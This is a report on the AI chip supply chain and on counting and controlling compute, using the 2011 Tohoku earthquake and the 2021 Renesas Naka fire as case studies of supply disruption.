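# What semiconductor supply disruptions teach about counting and controlling AI computing power

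## How AI chips are made and what counting or controlling them requires

Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These AI chips are accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each one combines one or more pieces of silicon that do the calculating with very fast memory in a single package. A small number of companies make the parts, many of them in East Asia. Since 2011, earthquakes, fires, wars, shortages and export controls have each cut off some of the world's chip supply, and what happened next is some of the best evidence of which suppliers the industry cannot do without. That evidence also matters for policy. The United States restricts who may buy AI chips, and researchers have drafted treaties under which inspectors would count them, and both depend on the supply chain having so few suppliers.

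### From wafer to server

Making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The steps fall into a few stages, which are easiest to see by following one product. At the Computex trade fair in May 2025, Nvidia showed a short film about its Blackwell chip, and the transcript *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) includes the narration. The film is publicity, but it names the companies involved.

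Nvidia designs the chip but does not manufacture it. Production starts with a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 12 inches across. Five firms make 90% of the world's silicon wafers, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The largest is Shin-Etsu Chemical of Japan.

The wafer goes to a fab, or chip factory, run by the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC, where hundreds of processing and printing steps build up the transistors layer by layer. The finest layers need EUV lithography, which prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and it shipped only 48 in 2025 and 44 the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced logic chip production.

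Cutting up the finished wafer and discarding the dies that fail testing leaves dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces that do the calculating. Each Blackwell chip uses two of them side by side, because the printing process can't make a single die as large as Nvidia wanted.

A logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so it needs a stack of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), next to it. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM at scale, with SK Hynix in the lead.

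CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, is TSMC's advanced packaging process for joining logic dies to memory stacks. It sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds only wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. In Nvidia's film, one interposer wafer holds 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks, enough for 16 chips with two dies and eight stacks each. TSMC does about 90% of this work itself, according to Akimitsu. The film also credits SPIL of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

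The assembly then sits on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that carries power and signals between the package and the larger board below. Ibiden of Japan is a leading maker. Substrates attract little attention. Where Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes manufacturing, it lists the company's foundries, its three memory suppliers and several assemblers, but no substrate maker. Epoch AI's cost estimates group substrates with power delivery under "auxiliary" parts.

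After packaging, the Taiwanese test company KYEC stress-tests each chip for several hours at 125 degrees Celsius. Chips that pass go on a board on which Foxconn's robots place more than 10,000 components. Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Dell and others then build the racks, each of which holds 72 Blackwell chips, contains about 1.2 million components and weighs 1,800 kilograms. A dozen companies can assemble a server, so this stage is less concentrated than lithography, where ASML is the only company that can make the machines that print these chips.

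### How long the steps take

Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and that CoWoS packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. HBM must be available when packaging begins, so it has to be ready at least about 8 weeks before the chip ships.

The figure for logic is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12. Some of the difference probably comes from counting from different starting points. The 10-week figure starts when a completed wafer leaves the fab. Testing and cutting then take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. By that count, the wafer is still in production sixteen weeks before shipment. All of these figures are model assumptions with wide ranges, and no one has published timings for individual chips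 that would settle the matter.

Researchers studying a disruption can use the production lags to work out when to look for its effects. Shipments of AI chips start to fall ten weeks or more after a fab stops, and about eight weeks after a packaging plant stops. The chips already in the pipeline delay the drop but do not make it smaller, because they were going to ship anyway.

Lags differ from lead times, which are the wait between an order and its delivery. Nvidia has had lead times of more than 12 months, mostly because orders were waiting for capacity rather than because of the physical work. Anyone who counts chips also has to allow for lags. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the HBM and packaging in the chips that ship in a given quarter to the quarter before, because otherwise inputs and outputs would not match.

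### Counting and controlling

Compute governance covers two activities, compute accounting and compute control. Compute accounting means knowing how many AI chips manufacturers have made, where the chips are and who holds them. Compute control means limiting who can get AI chips or the means to make them, or setting conditions on that access.

Accounting for chips has three parts, and success at one does not bring success at the others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports Epoch AI's attempt to do it from the outside. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Finding the owners was much easier than finding the locations, although Epoch AI looked only for large sites and a determined effort would locate more chips.

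Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They separate visibility (seeing who is developing and using AI) from allocation (steering compute towards some projects and away from others) and enforcement (holding people to the rules). They argue that compute suits all three because it is detectable, excludable (the holder of a chip can keep others from using it), quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. Data and algorithms are less suitable because they are easy to copy.

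It is possible to count chips without controlling them, and to control them without counting them. A perfect register of chips would not stop any sales, while an embargo on lithography machines limits a country's chip production even if no one knows how many chips the country has.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shows why an AI agreement might need to both count and control chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer does) and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Outsiders can see little of a training run, and the two governments would not trust each other's reports. Chips are expensive, specialised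 and needed in the thousands, so the draft bases verification on finding existing chips, tracking new ones and monitoring their use. The count would have to be detailed, because the draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside a monitored site. While members would have to account for their chips, export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs would keep countries outside the coalition from building their own supply.

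Monitoring data centres could be enough for a domestic regulator, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A hostile state, though, could build data centres in secret or spread one training run across several of them. Chip production may be easier to monitor, because fewer than 20 fabs make the relevant AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten also combine accounting and control. They would account for every new AI chip by tracking it from the fab to its installation. To control the chips, they would refuse by default any transfer outside the regime and halt any fab that inspectors cannot track. They judge this sufficient as of 2026, but only on technical grounds, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty. That is a large omission, because the plants belong to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

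Export controls require counting when they depend on conditions about supply, but simpler restrictions do not. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, proposed a simple restriction on the "chokepoints" in China's chip industry, meaning inputs that are necessary for advanced chips and available only from the United States and its allies. The aim was to keep China dependent on imported chips. More recent rules add conditions. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, licences to sell the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China require evidence that the exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. To check this, someone has to work out how many wafers and how much memory and packaging the chips require, then compare those amounts with world supply. The licence Nvidia received in February 2026 also requires every H200 to be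 inspected in the United States before it goes to the buyer.

### Seven tests for a link

A link is one step in the supply chain, or one supplier at that step. People often call a link critical without saying for what. Two meanings matter here:

- A **single point of failure** is a link whose loss cuts output further down the chain before stocks or other suppliers can fill the gap.
- A **point of leverage** is a link at which an authority can count AI chips, or restrict them, for years and without stopping much else.

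A failure lasts weeks or months and hurts every buyer. Leverage has to last, and has to affect AI chips more than the chips in phones and cars. Khan's "chokepoint" is close to this idea of leverage, but it leaves out the side effects. The seven tests below were devised for this report to assess the cases that follow, and don't come from an official standard or the literature. The first four are for points of failure, and the last three are additional tests for points of leverage.

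| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Can production go on without this input, or with a substitute? |
| Concentration | How much of the supply comes from one firm, one plant or one region? |
| Stock cover | How long would existing stocks last at the normal rate of use? |
| Replacement time | How long does it take to repair a lost source or bring another supplier into use? |
| AI share | What part of the link's output goes into AI chips? |
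| Ease of counting | Does the link handle separate items that an inspector could count and check against records? |
| Legal reach | Does a government that wants to act have authority over the supplier? |

How necessary an input is has little to do with its price. Akimitsu shows that if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. At a share of 1%, a 10% price rise adds 0.1%. The price of gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts, could therefore rise sharply with little effect on the price of a server. But if there is no gallium to buy, the chips that need it cannot be made. The same holds for the larger parts of an AI chip. HBM made up about two-thirds of component costs at the end of 2025, and logic dies only 13–14% by Epoch AI's estimate, but the chip cannot compute without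 logic dies.

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares and multiplies by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. TSMC's 90% share of CoWoS gives 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100, before adding anything for the small suppliers. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is about 1.2 for CoWoS and, using Akimitsu's score of 4,174, about 2.4 for HBM. The index is useful for comparing links in the supply chain, but it ignores where suppliers are located. Five competing suppliers in one valley would score far lower than a monopoly, even though a single earthquake could disrupt them all. By Akimitsu's figures, 92% of leading-edge logic production is in Taiwan, and for a study of disruptions that matters at least as much as any firm's market share.

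Losing a sole supplier doesn't always stop production quickly. ASML has a monopoly, but its scanners last for years. If it shipped nothing for six months, fabs would keep printing chips with the scanners they have, provided that spare parts and servicing continued, but their capacity would grow more slowly. A shortage of a chemical that fabs use every day could stop production sooner, even if the chemical has several suppliers. The yardstick therefore includes stock cover and replacement time. Replacement time includes both construction and qualification, which means proving that a new supplier's work is good enough. Nvidia warns investors that qualifying a new foundry or subcontractor can cause delays.

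AI share, one of the three tests for leverage, separates links that otherwise look alike. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. A limit on advanced logic production would mostly affect phones and PCs. Counting is also easier where AI share is high, because most of what an inspector sees is relevant.

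### The shortfall rule

The first four tests combine into a rough calculation. Suppose an accident removes a share *s* of the world's supply of some input for *T* weeks, and that other sources replace, on average over the period, a fraction *r* of what is missing. Each week the world goes short by *s*(1 − *r*) of a normal week's use. Over the whole period:

gap = *s* × (1 − *r*) × *T* weeks of world use

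Output further down the chain falls only if the gap is larger than stock cover.

If a supplier with 30% of the market is out of action for 26 weeks and competitors make up half of the loss, the shortfall is 0.30 × 0.5 × 26 = 3.9 weeks of world use. An industry with six weeks of stock can cover that shortfall. With two weeks of stock, it draws down 0.15 of a week's supply every week, runs out after about 13 weeks, and has 15% less of the input than it needs for the rest of the outage. The buyers who go without are often those who pay least. Epoch AI thinks that designers of AI chips could get a larger share of advanced logic by outbidding other customers, but could not do the same with HBM or CoWoS because they already took most of the supply.

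The rule holds only if companies share their stocks, and often they cannot or will not. Suppose the lost supplier's customers bought from no one else and now receive all of the replacement supply. The gap of 3.9 weeks of world use is then 13 weeks of their own use. If every company in the industry holds six weeks of stock, these customers run out after 12 weeks, with 14 weeks still to go, while their competitors keep their full stocks. A gap larger than world stocks therefore reliably indicates a shortage, but a smaller gap can also cause one.

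## The Tohoku earthquake of 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and eastern Japan was short of electricity for weeks. Japan then had about 23% of the world's chipmaking capacity, and its companies held 55 to 60% of the market for chipmaking materials, according to figures from the trade association SEMI published in Circuits Assembly.

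The worldwide chip shortage that analysts forecast within days of the earthquake mostly did not happen. But car factories stood idle, and Toyota took three months to return to normal output, partly because of disruption at a chip factory several steps up its supply chain. Most of the alarm came from lost supplies of silicon wafers, a resin for chip packages, and microcontrollers, the small computers that run a car's electronics.

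### Silicon wafers

The earthquake stopped production at Shin-Etsu's Shirakawa plant in Fukushima prefecture, which made about 20% of the world's silicon wafers, and at the American company MEMC's Utsunomiya plant, which made another 5%. Cuya (2011), in *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material*, reported a warning from the market research firm IHS iSuppli that losing a quarter of the supply could have a major effect on chip production worldwide.

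Repairs were slow. Evertiq reported that MEMC aimed to resume full production of its 300 mm wafers by mid-May. Shin-Etsu partly restarted its Shirakawa plant on 20 April and hoped to return to its pre-earthquake output by late June or July, according to CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011).

Yet world wafer shipments rose in the quarter after the earthquake. SEMI counted 2.29 billion square inches in the first quarter of 2011 (Shen, *Wafer area shipments up 3% in 1Q11, says SEMI*). *Increase in Second Quarter 2012 Silicon Wafer Shipments* (SEMI, 2012) gives 2.447 billion for the second quarter of 2012, 2% more than a year earlier, so shipments in the second quarter of 2011 must have been about 2.40 billion. Shipments for all of 2011 fell by 3%, to 9.04 billion (SEMI, 2012). But subtracting the first two quarters shows that the drop came in the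 second half of the year, when most of the damaged plants were running again, and weak demand explains it better than the earthquake does.

The shortfall rule gives a similar answer. Suppose both plants made nothing until their target dates and nobody else made up the difference. The loss from Shirakawa would then be 0.20 × 16 = 3.2 weeks of world use if the plant recovered at the end of June, or 4.0 weeks if it recovered at the end of July. Utsunomiya would add about half a week. Chipmakers held two to three months of wafers, according to *The aftermath of the Japanese earthquake* (2011), more than enough to cover the combined gap of 3.7 to 4.5 weeks. Those stocks would also have covered a complete stop at Shirakawa until October, when an iSuppli analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* expected the plant to be back at full strength. The real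 gap was smaller because Shin-Etsu shipped wafers it had made before the earthquake and turned to its other plants around the world, as Evertiq (2011) reported.

These averages understate how exposed some buyers were. Shirakawa mainly made the 300 mm wafers that memory and advanced logic chips need, so its share of that size was probably above 20%. Inventories also varied. According to MIT CTL's *SC Response*, a list of disruptions compiled at the time, a Merrill Lynch analyst thought TSMC had only about 30 days of inventory. Analysts also expected Shin-Etsu to serve its biggest customers first. That was a threat to small foundries such as Grace Semiconductor in Shanghai, which got two-thirds of its wafers from Japan.

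### Resin for chip packages

BT (bismaleimide triazine) resin goes into many of the substrates under packaged chips. Liu (2011) reports in *Smart-Phone Suppliers Facing Threat in Disruption of Supply Chain* that Mitsubishi Gas Chemical had about 50% of the market and Hitachi Chemical 40%, and that neither had a plant outside Japan. On 14 March Mitsubishi Gas Chemical told customers that it was suspending supply and new orders while it checked its plants. Two Taiwanese substrate makers had limited stocks, with enough for a month at Kinsus and two weeks at Unimicron. Liu warned that Apple, Samsung and other phone makers might have to stop shipping if the suspension lasted more than a month.

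That fear was reasonable, because with 90% of supply gone, a two-week stock lasts 2.2 weeks and a month's stock lasts less than five. Buyers could not quickly switch to another resin, because the resin affects the chip's design and performance, as an analyst told Supply Chain Management Review. Some buyers had more options than others. Qualcomm said it had buffer stock and could use epoxy-based laminates in some of its packages.

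In the event the outage was short. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical planned to restart at a quarter of its former output in early April and to be ready for full production from the beginning of May, according to Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May*. That makes about three weeks at zero and four at a quarter. The four partial weeks recover one of the seven lost weeks, so *r* is 1/7:

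gap = 0.50 × (1 − 1/7) × 7 = 3.0 weeks of world use

The dates of Hitachi Chemical's outage are harder to establish. Lee reports in *Major BT resin producers recovering from Japan earthquake, say IC substrate makers* that by early April substrate makers were describing both companies as recovering faster than expected. If Hitachi Chemical lost two to four weeks of output, that adds 0.8 to 1.6 weeks, for a total of 3.8 to 4.6 weeks. A company with two weeks of stock would run short, while one with a month's stock would have roughly enough.

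What happened looks much like that. Lee reported in *Supply of BT resin for IC substrate products remains steady* that resin supply was steady by mid-April, but that substrate makers expected their April revenue to be 10% lower than in March. At the end of April, the packaging company SPIL was still waiting longer than usual for substrates, Lee and Shen reported in *Normal substrate supply to resume in June, says SPIL chairman*. The shortage was mild but lasted longer than the outage that caused it. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical is still the largest supplier of these materials, and demand for AI chips has since delayed its shipments again, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip boom sparks BT substrate materials shortage*.

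### Why the forecasts were wrong

In March 2011 iSuppli expected shortages to begin around the start of April and their effects to linger until the third quarter, TWICE reported. iSuppli also raised its forecast for growth in chip revenue that year from 5.8% to 7.0%, because it thought scarcity would push up memory prices, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Japan crisis raises prices*. Revenue grew by 0.4%, to $299.5 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Posts Record-Breaking Revenues Despite 2011 Challenges* (2012). Revenue alone is a poor test, since the world economy was weak and floods in Thailand did more damage in the autumn. A better test is IHS iSuppli's own review a few months later, in which it judged the earthquake's effect severe for car electronics, moderate for consumer electronics, mild for computing and wireless, and absent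 for wired communications.

One reason was that chipmakers had been building up stocks for five quarters and had two to four weeks' supply, according to Circuits Assembly. The forecasters knew about the stocks but used them mainly to estimate when the shortage would start. They should also have asked whether the plants would be running again by then.

SEMI attributed the overwhelming majority of the disruption to power cuts, which end sooner than repairs do. In March, iSuppli reported damage to about 40% of the wafer capacity of Renesas Electronics, Japan's main maker of car chips. But that figure included the company's Takasaki plant, where the production equipment was intact and managers were waiting for the power company to end its planned outages. Takasaki was back at full output on 12 April, according to Semiconportal's *Quake damage recovery list*. Counting every stopped plant as damaged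 made the loss look larger and longer than it was. An aftershock on 7 April set back the recovery by cutting power to two other Renesas plants, one of which had returned to full operation the day before.

That left one Renesas plant with serious damage.

### One factory behind several suppliers

Renesas made 44% of the world's car microcontrollers in 2010, and its Naka factory, north-east of Tokyo, alone made 20%. The fullest account of the factory's loss is Matsuo (2015), *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*. Walls and ceilings collapsed, and the shaking damaged or destroyed hundreds of precision machines. The clean rooms were no longer clean, and people could walk into them in street shoes.

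Car companies, electronics firms, equipment makers and builders sent up to 2,500 people a day to help around the clock. The timetable below combines Matsuo's account with Semiconportal's list and a notice from Renesas Electronics (2011).

| Date in 2011 | Recovery at Naka |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Renesas expects mass production to restart in September |
| 29 March | Target moves forward to July |
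| 23 and 25 April | Test production begins |
| 1 and 6 June | Mass production restarts on the 200 mm and 300 mm lines |
| 1 August | First shipments, after about two months of processing |
| End of September | Expected return to full shipments, with help from other plants |

For the world as a whole, this was the smallest of the three losses. Naka made no car microcontrollers for about 12 weeks, which is 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 weeks of world use. If output then averaged half of normal for two months, the loss grows to 3.2 weeks. But companies that depended on Naka could not use anyone else's chips, so they lost about 16 weeks of their own supply. Renesas later urged customers to hold 3.5 to 4.5 months of stock, or roughly 15 to 20 weeks.

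Toyota and Honda were among the companies that depended on Renesas's Naka plant, although neither bought from Renesas directly. A carmaker buys complete electronic systems from first-tier suppliers, which buy parts from second-tier suppliers, and so on up the chain. Toyota had tried to avoid relying on one source, cutting the share of electronic control systems it bought from Denso, its traditional supplier, from 74% in 1992 to 44% by 2007. Honda used Denso, Keihin and Hitachi Automotive Systems. After the earthquake, it turned out that all of these suppliers bought the same microcontrollers from Renesas, which made them at Naka.

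Toyota could trace its parts to second-tier suppliers but generally did not track companies beyond them, and Renesas may have been in the fourth or fifth tier. Toyota took a week to list 500 parts, from 200 locations, that would be hard to get. It was still short of 150 of them in April and 30 in May. Honda at first could not reach 44 of its 113 suppliers in the affected area.

It is unclear how much of the lost car production was due to Naka. Toyota's output in Japan was 78% lower in April than a year earlier and still 16% lower in June. Honda's was down 81% in April and 51% in June, while Nissan's was back at its previous level in May. Matsuo suggests that the shared dependence on Naka may explain these differences. It can only be part of the explanation, because Toyota was short of hundreds of other parts and had mostly recovered by June, two months before Naka shipped anything. Toyota's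 suppliers must have had microcontrollers in stock or found some elsewhere.

Shortages of other small parts did similar damage. Hitachi made more than half the world's supply of one type of air-flow sensor, which sold for about $90 at retail. Peugeot usually kept a ten-day supply of the sensors. When deliveries slowed, Peugeot and General Motors cut production in Europe and the United States.

### Why there was no second source

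Matsuo finds it hard to imagine that nobody at Toyota knew about the dependence on Renesas, and assumes that Denso did. That is a guess, since Matsuo relied mostly on press reports and did not interview Toyota. But if it's right, Toyota could know about the risk and still have no alternative supplier, which is a worse problem than missing information.

Carmakers' quality requirements were part of the trouble. They accept about one defective chip in a million, compared with about 200 in a million for consumer goods, and want chips to last 20 years through heat, cold and vibration. Matsuo thinks that few companies could meet these requirements at an acceptable price, and that two of them were probably Renesas Technology and NEC Electronics. These two companies merged to form Renesas Electronics in April 2010, less than a year before the earthquake.

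Software tied buyers to a particular chip. The microcontrollers were catalogue products, but Denso and others wrote their own programs for them, and writing a second version for another maker's chip would have cost too much. Even a faithful copy might behave differently, because chips can carry out the same instructions at different speeds. In a fuel injection system, a small difference in timing requires long adjustment before the car is safe to drive.

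Buyers also certified the production line. Once a customer had approved a line, Renesas could not easily change its equipment or process, and one critic Matsuo cites argued that this may have prolonged the recovery. Moving production between Renesas's own plants was also difficult because they had come from Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric and NEC, and each had its own methods. Renesas eventually chose the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries as an outside source for car microcontrollers because it had taken over an old Hitachi fab that some Renesas engineers knew. In June, other plants were supplying only 10% of Naka's former capacity, and Renesas expected them to reach 50% by October.

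Naka's car microcontrollers were not advanced technology, and the plant made them on an older line than its mobile phone chips. Toyota had also replaced lost parts quickly before. In 1997 a fire destroyed production at Aisin Seiki, which made 80 to 90% of several of Toyota's brake parts. Other suppliers took over the work, and Toyota was running normally within six days. Those suppliers could machine a brake part from its drawings, but they could not reproduce a certified chip and the software written for it in the same way.

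After the earthquake, Renesas set a target of restarting the factory within one month if another such earthquake struck. A fire there tested the plan in 2021.

### How far the shock spread

Naka is one case, chosen because it went badly. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) measured the effect across the whole Japanese economy. They used a credit-reporting agency's records of about half of all Japanese firms, which named each firm's suppliers and customers. They compared firms' sales growth in the year after the earthquake by how many steps along the supply chain separated them from the disaster area.

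Sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower for firms with a customer there. Firms linked to the area only through another company also grew more slowly, by 2.8 points for customers of the disaster-area firms' customers and 2.1 points for suppliers of their suppliers.

The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so the 2.2-point fall in their growth would by itself have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the total effect was 0.47 points, compared with 0.21 in a version of their model with no trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country. Both estimates depend on the model, unlike the sales comparisons. The data are annual and name firms but not products, so they can show that a shock passed between two companies but not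 which part was missing.

A recent simulation shows how much that omission can matter. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, used a commercial database of about 77,000 firms in the car industry and 197,000 links between them. In the model, a firm that loses a supplier fails if it can't find a replacement. They compared two rules for which firms count as replacements. The loose rule accepts any firm that shares at least one product with the lost supplier, which gives the typical buyer about 31,000 candidates. The strict rule accepts only firms that offer something similar to the exact product lost, which leaves about 830. When a major supplier failed, the resulting chain of failures was four to five times larger under the strict rule.

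That multiple is uncertain. Only 6% of the links in the database name a product, so the researchers had to fill in the rest. Other reasonable settings gave multiples from 1.2 to 18, though the direction was always the same. Product data also helped to identify dangerous suppliers in advance. A ranking based only on the pattern of links identified 20 of the 50 suppliers that did the most damage, while one that also accounted for substitutes identified 32.

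They also simulated an earthquake like that of 2011 striking today's industry. A typical run knocked out about 1,260 firms, 336 of them outside the affected region, and each of the five main Japanese carmakers failed in at least 94% of runs. After the 2011 earthquake, all five recovered within months. Failed firms never reopen in the model, so the result is best read as a measure of how exposed the carmakers are. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats products with similar names as substitutes. Another company's microcontroller would count as a replacement for one from Naka, regardless of certification and software.

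### Mapping chip firms from outside

Even if companies do not know their own distant suppliers, an outsider may be able to piece the network together from public information. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) tried this for the semiconductor industry in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*. They collected archived pages, dating from 2015 to 2025, from chip companies' websites and used a language model to find statements that one firm supplied, owned or worked with another. This produced a network of more than 1,300 firms.

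They checked it against S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the firms that appeared in both, the websites yielded 1,692 supply links and the database 3,031, with only 380 in both. So 78% of the website links were not in the database, and 87% of the database links were not found through the websites. If the two sources had found links independently, this overlap would imply about 13,500 links in total (1,692 × 3,031 ÷ 380), about three times as many as the two sources found together. This estimate is rough because well-known relationships are likely to turn up in both sources, which would make the true total higher, while errors by the language model would make it lower.

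The method is cheap and can track changes over time, so it is useful for finding relationships that nobody had listed. It can't support an inventory, because the links don't include quantities and most supply relationships never appear on a website. A large company also often has one site for all its operations, so the data would show the company but not a shared factory such as Naka. TSMC was missing from the web archive, and the researchers had to add it separately.

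### Where reporting has to start

In early 2011, Toyota's electronics suppliers all depended on the same factory, at Naka, but a list of those suppliers would have suggested that Toyota's sourcing had become safer. Denso's share had dropped from 74% to 44%, which cut its contribution to the concentration index from 5,476 points to 1,901. Adding Honda's records would not have revealed the problem, because a list of first-tier suppliers does not show the factory they share.

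Renesas, on the other hand, knew which customers were buying from which production line, so a government looking for the shared dependence could have started with that one company. Reports in any system of compute accounting therefore have to name the plant as well as the company, since only one of Renesas's ten wafer-processing sites in Japan mattered here. They also have to follow chips beyond the first buyer, because Renesas could see its sales to the next buyer but not which car each chip ended up in. For AI chips, that means starting with the fabs and the memory and packaging plants and following their output forward, rather than starting with a buyer's own list of suppliers, such as the one in Nvidia's annual report.

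Toyota tried to build the record itself, as a buyer. By summer 2011 it had a database for estimating the effect of a stoppage at any factory in Japan. In October, floods hit Thailand, which the database did not cover, and Toyota again faced possible shortages of about 100 parts.

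## The Renesas factory fire of 2021

At 2:47 a.m. on 19 March 2021, a fire broke out at Naka, the Renesas factory whose shutdown after the 2011 earthquake had left carmakers short of microcontrollers. An electrical fault had ignited a machine that plates copper onto wafers to form their wiring by sending too much current through it. Firefighters took more than five hours to put the fire out. Nobody was hurt and the building was sound, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). The fire burned about 600 square metres (5% of the first-floor clean room) and 11 machines (about 2% of the building's equipment).

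The fire stopped all production in N3, the building that processes 300 mm wafers. Two thirds of N3's chips went into cars, according to Kelly in *Japan calls for Renesas help from equipment makers at home and overseas*. The Japan Times (2021) put Renesas's share of the world market for car microcontrollers at about 30%. Renesas restarted production 29 days after the fire, just within the one-month target it had set after the 2011 earthquake, but at less than a tenth of normal output. It reached full output 97 days after the fire.

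### Why so few machines stopped the whole line

Smoke spread well beyond the flames. A clean room's air must be almost free of particles, but the fire filled this one with soot and damaged its air conditioning and pure water supply. Although most of the machines had not burned, Renesas could not use them until it had cleaned the room.

The fire did not spread to the second floor, but production there had to stop too. Wafers needed work on both floors, so running the second floor alone would have produced only unfinished wafers. Renesas later expected to ship the surviving wafers from the first floor about 60 days after the fire and those from the second floor after about 90 days, which suggests that the second-floor wafers had more processing left.

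The 2% figure is also an average over machines that do different jobs. A line can't run faster than its slowest step, so its capacity after an accident is

capacity = the smallest value, over all steps, of (machines left ÷ machines before)

if every machine was busy beforehand and the machines at each step are alike. N3 had seven copper-plating machines, and the fire damaged three of them, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). The four that remained could handle at most 4/7, or 57%, of the usual wafers. The line had about 550 machines, according to a Nikkei report cited by Kwon, in *Concerns Over Prolonged Car Semiconductor Supply Shortage Due to Renesas Fire*. Losing just those three, about 0.5% of the total, would therefore have cost the line 43% of its output, even with a spotless clean room.

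The first count of the damage was too low. By 30 March, Renesas had inspected more than 90% of the first-floor equipment and found another 12 affected machines, bringing the total to 23, according to its *UPDATE 4* (2021).

### Fourteen weeks to full output

| Date in 2021 | Days after the fire | State of the N3 line |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April | 21 | Clean room back in operation |
| 17 April | 29 | Production restarts at just under 10% of capacity |
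| 28 April | 40 | Just under 40%, against a target of 50% by the end of April |
| 31 May | 73 | 88% |
| 24 June | 97 | 100% |
| 29 July | 132 | Shipments at about 90% of their old level |
| Mid-August | about 150 | Shipments expected to pass their old level |

Cleaning and repairs took up most of the first four weeks. As many as 1,600 people a day came from equipment makers, materials suppliers, builders and other companies, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). They reinforced beams, replaced the air filters in the ceiling and cleaned the walls, the floor and the spaces above and below the room.

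After that, the recovery depended on how soon Renesas could get replacement machines running. According to Kwon's report, plating machines are rarely available on the open market, and even one with exactly the right specifications would take at least a month to bring into use. In late March Renesas expected to get only 11 of the 23 machines in April, and some not until after June. By 19 April it had secured 17 for that month. It decided it could reach full capacity without four of the others, partly because the new machines were faster than the old ones.

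The last machine the line needed was for CMP (chemical-mechanical polishing), which flattens the wafer between layers. It arrived on 27 May, ten weeks after the fire, as Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021) reported, and took weeks to set up. The line was back at 100% four weeks after the delivery, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). The research firm TrendForce had initially predicted that recovery would take about three months, while Renesas was talking mainly about restarting within one month, according to Evertiq's *Renesas fire to exacerbate tight supply of automotive MCUs*.

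Shipments lagged behind production, as they had in 2011. In March Renesas expected full shipments about 100 days after the fire. In April it added 7 to 10 days, and in June it moved the date to the third week of July, but it missed that date too. On Renesas' *Second Quarter of the Year Ended December 31, 2021 Conference Call* (2021), its chief executive, Hidetoshi Shibata, blamed a run of equipment faults. Some of the large new parts needed adjusting, and a lithography machine stood idle until Renesas could replace a component that had failed for reasons unrelated to the fire. Shibata said faults like these happen all the time. Renesas normally absorbs them with stock and a little spare capacity, but by July it had neither.

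### What the fire cost

Renesas first estimated the loss at about 17 billion yen for each month that N3 was shut down. Nine days later it corrected the estimate to about 13 billion yen, because the first figure had included other production lines.

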